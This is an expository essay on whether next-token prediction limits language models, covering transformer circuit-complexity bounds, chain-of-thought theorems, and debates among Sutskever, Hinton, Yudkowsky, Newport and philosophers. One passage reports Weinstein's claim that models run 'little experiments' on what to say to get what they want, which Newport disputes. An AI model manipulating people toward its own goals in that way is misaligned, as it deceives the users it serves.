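Even a complete record of the hardware can leave the procedure unclear. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated every transistor while the chip ran three video games, so they could record anything and repeat any experiment. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only one game happens to need when it starts, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The methods found plenty of structure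 in the data but no useful account of how the chip processes information.

The study tested a particular set of methods, and others may do better. The chip's designers didn't have this trouble because they knew what each part was for. Nobody designed the weights of a language model, so a researcher who wants to know its algorithm starts much as Jonas and Kording did, with every number available but no design to explain them.

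An argument from arithmetic can still succeed if it covers every possible setting of the weights. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes how hard this is in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). One example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A proof that no fast method exists would have to rule out every possible set of weights and every other efficient algorithm, and Fortnow sees no good approach. However, theorists have proved a limit of this kind for a single forward pass of a transformer.

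### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

The proof treats the network as a circuit. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If gates work in parallel whenever they can, depth also measures how long the circuit takes.

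The class TC$^0$ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A machine with enough processors could solve these problems in parallel in a fixed amount of time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC$^0$ in one forward pass. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision, with on the order of $\log n$ bits for each number in the network when the input has $n$ tokens.

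Each layer can be computed by a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input. Attention first multiplies short lists of numbers to score each earlier token, then adds up as many as $n$ weighted vectors. Adding many small numbers is a kind of counting, which majority gates can do in a fixed depth. The feed-forward step handles each token separately, so its depth is also fixed. A stack of 80 layers is therefore 80 times as deep as one layer, and a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

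Merrill and Sabharwal connect this limit to the success of transformers. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because chips can process all the positions of a passage at once, and a network built for that has few steps that must run one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any architecture that can be trained at such a scale to have similar restrictions.

The precision assumption matters because a number with unlimited digits could store an unlimited amount of information. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use, so the result does not depend on the exact number of bits. Real chips use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer. *LED* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, gives the known bound that one pass with constant precision stays within AC$^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have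 no majority gates.

TC$^0$ is still a large class that includes sorting, counting, and adding, multiplying or dividing whole numbers of any length. So this theorem does not rule out a network multiplying a pair of thousand-digit numbers in a single pass, which no person can do in their head. Tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before appear to lie outside the class.

### Five books on a shelf

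Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E, and somebody swaps them two at a time:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| Positions 1 and 5 | E A B D C |
| Positions 3 and 4 | E A D B C |

The task is to read a long list of swaps and give the final order. The obvious method is to track the current order and update it with each swap. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the sequence matters. Making the first two swaps above in the opposite sequence would give B C A D E instead of C A B D E.

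With only two books, counting the swaps is enough. An even number leaves the books where they were and an odd number reverses them, so the task is in TC$^0$. Cleverer shortcuts exist for three and four books, but none is known for five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC$^1$, a class that contains TC$^0$ and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five books through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

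He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related problem in *Ceiling of a Task*. Each input token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network had to give the result of applying the whole series. A random guess is right 1 time in 60. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on series of 8 to 128 rearrangements.

Networks that learned to write down the running result after each rearrangement answered correctly for series of every length. Accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues erased these intermediate results before the network answered. Networks trained without intermediate results did well on short series but collapsed on longer ones, though those with more layers could handle longer series before collapsing.

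This experiment fits the theory closely. It also included networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of predicted tokens. Erasing the working reduced these networks to guessing too. The bound limits what any setting of the weights can compute, so a different training objective cannot lift it. It therefore does not support the claim that next-token prediction in particular makes a model incapable.

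A task can be out of reach for shallow circuits in several ways, which He and colleagues distinguish. A theorem that no shallow circuit solves every case does not rule out a network that gets 99.9% of cases right. On some tasks, every shallow circuit must fail on a sizeable share of inputs, and on the hardest, none can do better than guessing. The five-object problem is among the hardest, provided that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ. For most tasks that people care about, nobody knows how well a shallow circuit can do.

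### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out its working is not limited to one forward pass, because each pass can use the results written in earlier passes. In the bookshelf example, the model can write "C B A D E", then apply the second swap to that line and write "C A B D E". The work for each line fits easily within one pass, and a list of $n$ swaps takes about $n$ lines. LeCun blames autoregressive generation for accumulating errors, but it also makes long calculations possible.

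Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe the gain from chain of thought as an increase in the number of serial steps a model can perform. The number of layers limits those steps when there is no chain, while a chain of $T$ tokens allows up to $T$ of them. They also trained networks on tasks that theorists believe to be serial, and found that without a chain the networks needed great depth or failed.

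Very short chains don't help in this way. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain whose length grows only with $\log n$ adds little, and *LED* gives the sharper result that such a model stays within TC$^0$. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves a result of this type. If the chain is short enough, there are so few possible chains that a circuit can hold every one and check them all at the same time. It checks whether each token is the one the model would have produced at that point and whether the chain ends in "yes". With two possible tokens, a chain of 10 has only 1,024 candidates, but a chain of 1,000 has $2^{1000}$, which is too many for this method to work.

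Longer chains bring the model up to the level of an ordinary computer. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with about $r(n)$ tokens of working on an input of length $n$, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(r(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r(n)^2 + n^2),$$

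where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. On the left, a transformer can imitate a computer at a cost of roughly one token per step. On the right, a computer can imitate the transformer, though it needs more steps because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

| Working allowed on an input of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
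| About $\log n$ tokens | Still only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About $n$ tokens | Among other things, the order of five books after $n$ swaps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) shows that sufficiently longer chains of thought can always solve more problems. The proof starts from a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Suppose that chains of length $t^9$ could solve nothing that chains of length $t$ cannot. A chain of length $t^9$ can carry out any computation that takes a computer $t^9$ steps, so by assumption a chain of length $t$ could solve the same problem, and a computer could imitate that shorter chain in about $t^3$ steps. Computers could then solve in about $t^3$ steps everything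 they can solve in $t^9$, which contradicts the 1960s theorem.

Le and colleagues then narrowed this gap with padding, which adds filler symbols to an input so that the same chain is shorter relative to the input. They concluded that lengthening the chain from $r(n)$ to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ makes new problems solvable for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, as long as $r(n)$ is at least $n$. For example, some problems can be solved with a chain of about $n^{1.01}$ tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $n$ tokens, and so not in a single pass. The proof applies to an idealized transformer with simplified attention and precision that grows with the input, and it does not identify an everyday task that needs the extra tokens.

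The tokens must also carry information. He and colleagues proved that if filler or a restatement of the question replaces the chain, the model can do only what a fixed number of passes allows. They then tested similar interventions on open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

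The mathematics results are weaker evidence than the results on rearrangements. Nobody knows how many of these benchmark problems a single pass could solve in principle, and a model that has learned to rely on its working may do badly without it, even on problems that don't require it. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

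A model that can use a chain won't necessarily use it reliably. In the bookshelf task, one wrong line spoils all the later ones, as in LeCun's formula, unless the model goes back and checks. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist but don't show whether training finds them.

A transformer can also get more serial steps without writing out tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews "looped" transformers, which send their internal vectors through the same layers again instead of producing a token each time. According to the results it summarizes, a looped model can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Looping adds more matrix multiplications in sequence but no new type of arithmetic, so the limit on a single pass comes from the number of sequential steps rather than the type of arithmetic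 in each step.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

Theorems of this kind describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model accepts a limited number of tokens. In the bookshelf example, instead of applying 1,000 swaps in sequence, one can combine them in pairs to get 500 rearrangements, combine those in pairs to get 250, and reach a single rearrangement after 10 rounds. If each layer of a network performed one round, 10 layers would handle about 1,000 swaps and 20 layers about a million. Large models have more than 20 layers, so if one fails on a list of 1,000 swaps, the theorem doesn't explain why. Its training may not have found the pairwise method.

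In a discussion of transformers and TC$^0$ on Fortnow's blog, Computational Complexity (2025), a commenter likewise noted that asymptotic results are hard to match with real systems and that a "shallow" network can still have hundreds of layers. Theorists also study several idealized transformers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists bounds for designs that differ in how attention works, how many bits each number has and whether a token can attend to later ones, so a result for one design need not hold unchanged for another.

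The other important assumption is that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ are different, which theorists have long believed but have not been able to prove. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) shows how this gap affects the practical question of whether a transformer can work out what a student has mastered from a deep tree of prerequisites. The paper finds a barrier for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, but leaves the question open for TC$^0$ in general and so for standard transformers.

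In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other hardness results, which have now lost their support. The bookshelf result does not depend on that hypothesis, but it depends on a different unproved conjecture.

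On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a limit on how efficiently arithmetic can compute the permanent of a square matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$, while the more familiar determinant is $ad - bc$. Efficient methods exist for computing the determinant of a large matrix using only additions and multiplications. The new proofs establish that the number of these operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

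This result does not carry over to neural networks, so it is not the theorem that the "just matrix multiplication" argument needs. The proofs concern circuits that only add and multiply exact quantities. Networks also apply nonlinear steps and work on numbers made of bits, so they can compute AND, OR and NOT as ordinary computers do. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that circuits restricted to arithmetic could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Those classes include TC$^0$ and NC$^1$.

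*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) and the post about matrix multiplication a day later review the week's new results, but neither includes a proof that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ. Whether P equals NP was also an open question in early December. Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP differ is not far off, while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime. Such a proof would not by itself settle the bookshelf question, since P and NP could differ even if TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ were the same.

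Some limits on a single pass have been proved without relying on a conjecture. At constant precision, a transformer cannot track two books through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, because that requires telling whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and theorists proved in the 1980s that AC$^0$ circuits cannot do this. At the higher precision allowed by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, every problem that one pass can solve can also be solved with very little memory. One pass therefore cannot solve problems that provably need more memory, such as deciding who wins from any given position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size. If TC$^0$ turned out to equal NC$^1$, a circuit of fixed depth could track the five books, but these limits would remain, as would Le and colleagues' proof that longer chains solve more problems.

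## The case that accurate prediction requires understanding

Some of the people who built today's language models agree that training rewards next-token prediction, but they argue that a model can't predict text very well without understanding what the text is about.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument with the example of a detective novel in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The novel has a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, so the next word the model must predict is the name. Sutskever said that as a model gets better at predicting words like this one, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

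Sutskever called text a "projection of the world". People with motives and feelings wrote it in particular situations, and they left regularities in it. On this view, a network that captures those regularities well enough ends up representing whatever produced them. Sutskever also made the point in terms of compression, saying that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Prediction and compression are linked because if a model gives a token probability $p$, a suitable code can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of a half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

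Sutskever also addressed the concern that Bender and Koller's octopus had only text to learn from. Networks that had never processed an image could still place red closer to orange than to blue. He explained that visual information gets into text slowly, so a text-only learner needs far more words than a person hears in a lifetime. He described this as an "exchange rate" between text and images, and denied that there is a sharp line between what text can and can't teach.

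Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, puts the argument more bluntly. Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, quotes him as saying that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." On this view, training a system to predict well forces it to understand. Hinton accepts the word "autocomplete" but says people who use it dismissively haven't thought about what a really good autocomplete would need.

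CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) describes a demonstration Hinton gave for television. He told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones did not. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, a point Hinton said he hadn't thought of.

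The riddle is evidence about GPT-4, but it is only one puzzle. It can't show that understanding is the *only* way to predict well, a premise Hinton's argument depends on. A commenter on Gelman's post asked how Hinton knew this, and pointed out that someone equally sure that ChatGPT doesn't understand could reverse the argument and conclude, from how good ChatGPT is at autocomplete, that understanding can't be the only way.

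Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, doubts the premise because of how he himself works. In research meetings he often lets a colleague's problem remind him of an old one and says whatever comes to mind, which is shallow but often helps. At other times he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels different. Gelman concludes that much useful completion needs little understanding. Introspection is weak evidence about mechanisms, as another of his commenters said, because the same mechanism can produce thinking that feels different. Still, his example makes it harder to assume that all good completions come from the same process.

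### No ceiling at human level

People also argue that a model trained on human writing can at best equal the humans who wrote it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutskever in 2023, Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. He said the model could extrapolate the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people, even if no such person existed.

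That reply depends on how well a model extrapolates, but an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, does not. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Anybody can write such a list by picking two primes, say 89 and 97, and putting their product, 8,633, in front. A predictor is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the list is still easy to write, but no published method could feasibly factor the products on ordinary computers.

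Much ordinary text has a similar asymmetry. A scientist writing the results section of a paper reports what happened in an experiment and doesn't need to have foreseen it. An author may have spent hours on a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes. A good predictor also has to anticipate which mistakes people will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's errors correctly without being equally prone to error herself.

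Yudkowsky wrote that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical human, but several readers objected that this compares nearly perfect performance on one task with adequate performance on another. Nobody perfectly predicts what their own eyes will see next either. One commenter suggested a narrower claim, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. The commenter noted that the same is true of chess and of computing the digits of pi.

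On that reading the argument is sound, and it refutes the claim that training on human text limits a model to human ability. It doesn't show that any model has exceeded human ability. Yudkowsky acknowledged this himself, remarking that GPT obviously wouldn't factor products of large primes. Another commenter objected that his closing line, "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", describes what the trained models are, while the post argues only about their task.

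### The ideal predictor

The arguments of Sutskever, Hinton and Yudkowsky are easier to assess with the loss formula split into two parts. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the real probability that token $x$ follows the context $c$, and $q(x \mid c)$ the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss in that context is

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\ln q(x \mid c) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\ln p(x \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

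The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the real probabilities, so the model cannot reduce it. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per toss, and no model can get its expected loss below that. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the errors in the model's probabilities add to the expected loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the real ones.

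In the earlier "Paris" example, the entropy is 0.50 nats, and the overconfident model, with its loss of 0.54, has a divergence of 0.04.

A predictor therefore achieves the lowest possible expected loss by giving every token its real probability in every context. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that such a predictor can match any distribution over whole texts. When it generates text one token at a time, it produces proofs, plans and working programs as often as the real authors would in the same context. Given all of a new detective novel except the last word, which names the criminal, it assigns each suspect as much probability as the clues and the author's habits justify.

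The ideal predictor's behaviour would show reasoning and planning at least as good as that in the text it predicts. The objective itself therefore does not rule out these abilities in a next-token predictor, contrary to the everyday slogan that a model "only predicts the next token".

But the ideal predictor is a mathematical object that differs in two ways from anything an engineer could train. First, $p$ describes all the text that people might write, while the training program has only a finite file. Nearly every long passage in that file occurs once, so a network could get almost zero loss on the file by memorizing it, like the network that stored its sums, and still fail on new text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the same difficulty for any learner. The learner must predict future data but can practise only on past data, so it may adopt superficial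 correlations that work only for the past.

The other difference is that the definition puts no limit on computation. In Yudkowsky's list, each product fully determines its prime factors, apart from their order. If the smaller factor always comes first, the entropy at those tokens is zero and all of the loss there is divergence. The ideal predictor would factor every number, however long. It would have the lowest possible loss, but the formula gives no procedure for factoring.

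The formula also doesn't settle whether the ideal predictor understands anything. On the ability-based accounts of understanding, it would, because its behavior would be as good as they could require. On the model-based accounts, the answer depends on its internal representations, which the formula doesn't determine, since an infinitely large table of probabilities would reach the same minimum.

### People against language models

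By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess passages from a large collection of web pages one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, got 56% on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

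Some of the gap exists because people aren't used to thinking in tokens, but how much is unknown. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though this may have had other causes.

Training scores a model on the probability it gives the actual next token, rather than on whether its top guess is right, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time and estimated how likely each was to be correct. People again did worse than small models, which may partly be because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. An earlier, much-cited estimate had put people well ahead of GPT-3, but Shlegeris and colleagues rejected it because it extrapolated far beyond the weak models it was based on.

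These results support Yudkowsky's point that human performance is not an upper limit on this task, but they are harder to reconcile with Hinton's. In 2022 people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, yet they predicted worse than models of its size. A system can therefore predict average web text better than people without understanding it as well as they do.

According to Shlegeris and colleagues, writing text and predicting it are different skills because a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Prediction also benefits from details that make no difference to coherence and from very broad knowledge, such as how common various rare names are. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) likewise warns psychologists that a model's word probabilities may depend on long-term and short-term memory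 far beyond a person's.

Hinton could reply that "really good" means much better than a small model from 2022. That may be right, but average accuracy above the human level evidently isn't enough, so he would need to say how good a predictor must be before understanding becomes the only way to improve.

### From the ideal to a trained network

Sutskever's conclusion is about real networks, which fall short of the ideal predictor. Gradient descent may never find good weights, even for an easy task. Bachmann and Nagarajan built such a task from small maps. In each map, several separate paths lead out from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model gets the start, the goal and a jumbled list of the links between neighbouring points, and has to write down the route. The easy method is to begin at the goal and follow the links back to the start.

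During training, a model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. Once it has the first step of the right route, it can find every later step by following the only link that leads onwards, without knowing the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned this trick, it learns nothing more from the later steps about how to choose an arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, and both failed on new maps of the same kind. In some settings, models succeeded when trained to predict several future tokens without seeing the earlier ones, so suitable weights existed that ordinary next-token training hadn't found.

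A model can fail in this way and still have a low average loss. Suppose there are five arms and the route has ten steps. A model that guesses the first step and gets the rest right has a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, on the first token and zero on the other nine, for an average of 0.16 nats. If it writes the route by itself, it reaches the goal one time in five.

For other tasks, suitable weights may not exist, as the theorems about single forward passes show. A network can also predict very well without learning the law that produced its data.

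Even if training works well, the average loss says very little about rare, difficult tokens. Suppose that one token in a million requires a real deduction. A model that narrows the answer to two equally likely names gives the right one a probability of 0.5, and a model that works it out gives it a probability of 1. The second model's average loss is lower by

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\,(\ln 1 - \ln 0.5) \approx 0.0000007 \text{ nats}.$$

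Now suppose a common word fills one position in twenty. Raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.51 at each of those positions lowers the average loss by about 0.001 nats, about 1,400 times as much. The detective's last word is a rare token, so two models could have nearly identical losses even if only one of them could solve the crime.

This calculation shows that we can't infer a model's skill at deduction from its average loss, which may have fallen a long way because the model learned grammar, common facts and the frequencies of names. Training could still teach deduction. A training text of a trillion tokens would contain a million of these rare cases, and gradient descent responds to each of them. One general skill may also help predict many different kinds of rare token, and those gains would add up.

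A model could also name the criminal without using the clues. It might pick the least suspicious character, as experienced readers do, or its training data might include a review that gives away the ending. A researcher could test whether the model uses the clues by changing one clue in an unpublished novel so that it points to somebody else, then checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

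Sutskever had some evidence of this more direct sort. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The researchers then found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews as good or bad. Hinton had evidence from an even smaller language model, which he introduced in 1985, according to R&D World. According to the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the model learned features of words from its prediction errors. It stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed some that it had not encountered before.

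Both cases show that a network can learn about something behind the words by predicting them. But the rare-token problem doesn't arise in either. Whether a customer liked a product affects the wording of the whole review, so a network that tracks this predicts many characters better. The criminal's identity may matter for far fewer tokens. A sentiment neuron is therefore good evidence that training produces widely useful features, but much weaker evidence that it produces a chain of deductions needed only once per book.

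Sutskever didn't present real models as ideal predictors. He told Huang that their reasoning had not yet reached the level of their other abilities and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their usefulness. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The argument that prediction requires understanding therefore has the same gap as the argument that prediction excludes it. Both infer the network's abilities from its training objective, without evidence about the trained network.

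### Somers and Newport

The journalist James Somers drew on evidence about the internals of language models in his 2025 *New Yorker* essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", which Newport summarizes in *When it Comes to AI*. Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, a definition he attributes in part to a 2003 book by Eric Baum. After talking to experts who study how language models work, he found that the mechanics of next-token prediction resemble thinking in this sense. He doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but says that it seems to know what it is talking about.

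The argument relies heavily on this definition, by which a program that forecasts tides from the motion of the moon thinks a little. That is no objection if the question is capability, but the argument then depends on the words "of the world". Queloz and Beckmann explain why these words matter with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's long catalogue of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler compressed the catalogue by finding the laws of planetary motion. A clerk could also shorten it by writing it in shorthand, which exploits patterns in the notation and is useless for predicting where Venus will be. A small file alone doesn't show which kind of pattern a compressor has found. Queloz and Beckmann ask which kind language models have found, and add that patterns in text can themselves be deep, as those of English grammar are.

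Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, largely agrees with Somers. He praises the essay for looking inside the models and accepts that their fixed networks can encode an impressive amount of understanding. He objects to people who go much further, such as the biologist Bret Weinstein, who told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a language model runs "little experiments" to discover what to say to make the things it wants happen. Newport answers that the same unchanging network produces every word, so a deployed model can't want anything and "doesn't plot or plan or learn".

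A language model with fixed weights may still be able to plan, although it can't learn by changing those weights during a conversation. A chess program's code also stays the same throughout a game, but the program examines moves far ahead and chooses between them as the position changes. A language model's input changes with every token it writes, so a fixed network could in principle compare several plans within a single pass, or write them out and choose one.

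## The case that neither description settles capability

Newport correctly says that the same unchanging network produces every word, and concludes that a language model can't plan. Many philosophers who study language models object to inferring what a machine cannot do from true descriptions like this one. They accept that pretraining rewards next-token prediction and that the hardware multiplies matrices, but argue that a system could fit both descriptions and still reason or plan.

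### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define the redescription fallacy as arguing that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because someone can explain its operations "in less abstract and more deflationary terms". The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is just neurons firing.

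Written out in full, the argument has three lines:

1. Everything the system does consists of operations of type D.
2. No system whose operations are all of type D can do X.
3. Therefore the system cannot do X.

This argument is valid, and the fallacy is to assume the middle line without evidence. Millière and Buckner accept arguments of this form if they come with evidence for that line. On a piano, for example, a struck string only gets quieter, so a pianist cannot make a held note swell as a violinist can, and this limit does follow from the hammers and strings. If TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, the theorems about single forward passes supply the same kind of premise for tracking five books on a shelf. Nobody has supplied one for reasoning or planning in general.

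Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about a language model: its architecture, training objective, size, training data, behaviour, and internal representations and computations. Engineers choose the first four before training starts. According to Millière and Buckner, these four are "often insufficient" to settle philosophical disputes about what such networks can do, which depend at least partly on what a network acquires in training.

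One example is a dispute that began in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for the way people recombine familiar parts into new thoughts, unless the networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a test of this ability called SCAN. A network has to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP, and the test commands combine familiar words in ways that the training commands did not. Early networks did much worse on the new commands than on the old ones. Later transformers reached good to perfect accuracy on tests of this kind, some with a modified architecture and some with extra training data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a standard transformer to recombine parts systematically by training it on a stream of different artificial tasks.

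Millière and Buckner also cite a study in which researchers kept training a network after it had reached high accuracy on its training data. It became much better at new examples that required hierarchical rules. The architecture, objective, size and data had not changed, so a description of those four things would have fitted the network both before and after it improved. The success of these specially trained networks does not show that any commercial chatbot has the same skill, but it does count against judging what a network can do from a description of it before training. The results also leave half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument unrefuted, because a network that passes may have learned to implement symbols and rules. Millière and Buckner say that behaviour alone cannot settle whether it has.

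### Number crunchers

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, focus on the word "just". A hard-nosed critic says that a model that seems to give advice is really just predicting tokens. Grzankowski and his colleagues ask why the critic stops there, since someone even more hard-nosed could say that the model doesn't predict tokens either and only crunches numbers.

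Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that "just a next-token predictor" is no more stable a stopping point for describing a model than "just a number cruncher". A critic might prefer the first description because training rewarded the model for predicting tokens correctly, and the computation was only a means to that end. But this reason appeals to how engineers developed the model, so the critic also has to consider the rest of its development, including the post-training that rewards helpful answers.

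Their argument is about a model's function, or what it is for, and this does not settle what the model can do. By their standard, the spray WD-40 is "just a water displacer" because its makers developed it to displace water, yet they agree that it is good at lubricating. Similarly, a model could be only a next-token predictor in function and still be good at algebra. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom they quote as a defender of the "just" view, seems to think something similar. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what these models do, and adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to them.

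Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that the reduction leaves some differences between systems unexplained. They imagine two systems that predict the next token, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball system can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much use on how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain this because both systems do it.

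A defender of the reduction can reply that the two systems learned from different texts, so the objective and data together explain the difference. The networks trained on sums are a harder case because they had the same objective and data. Only their procedures explain why one gets 347 + 285 right and the other doesn't.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare reducing a language model to next-token prediction with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins developed. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. But some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves within a genome, even when this damages the way the genome works. To understand such a case, a biologist has to follow selection on both the gene and the whole genome, since the two act in opposite directions. Likewise, knowing that a model writes its paragraphs token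 by token doesn't tell us what it has learned about how sentences and paragraphs fit together.

They think the label has practical consequences. If everyone were convinced that these systems only predict tokens, they write, it would be "hard to see why we should think they might pose an existential threat". They may be right about how people would react, but the label doesn't settle how much of a threat the systems pose. Similarly, engineers who know that a flood is just water moving downhill still have to work out how high it will rise.

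### Arguments from a model's origins

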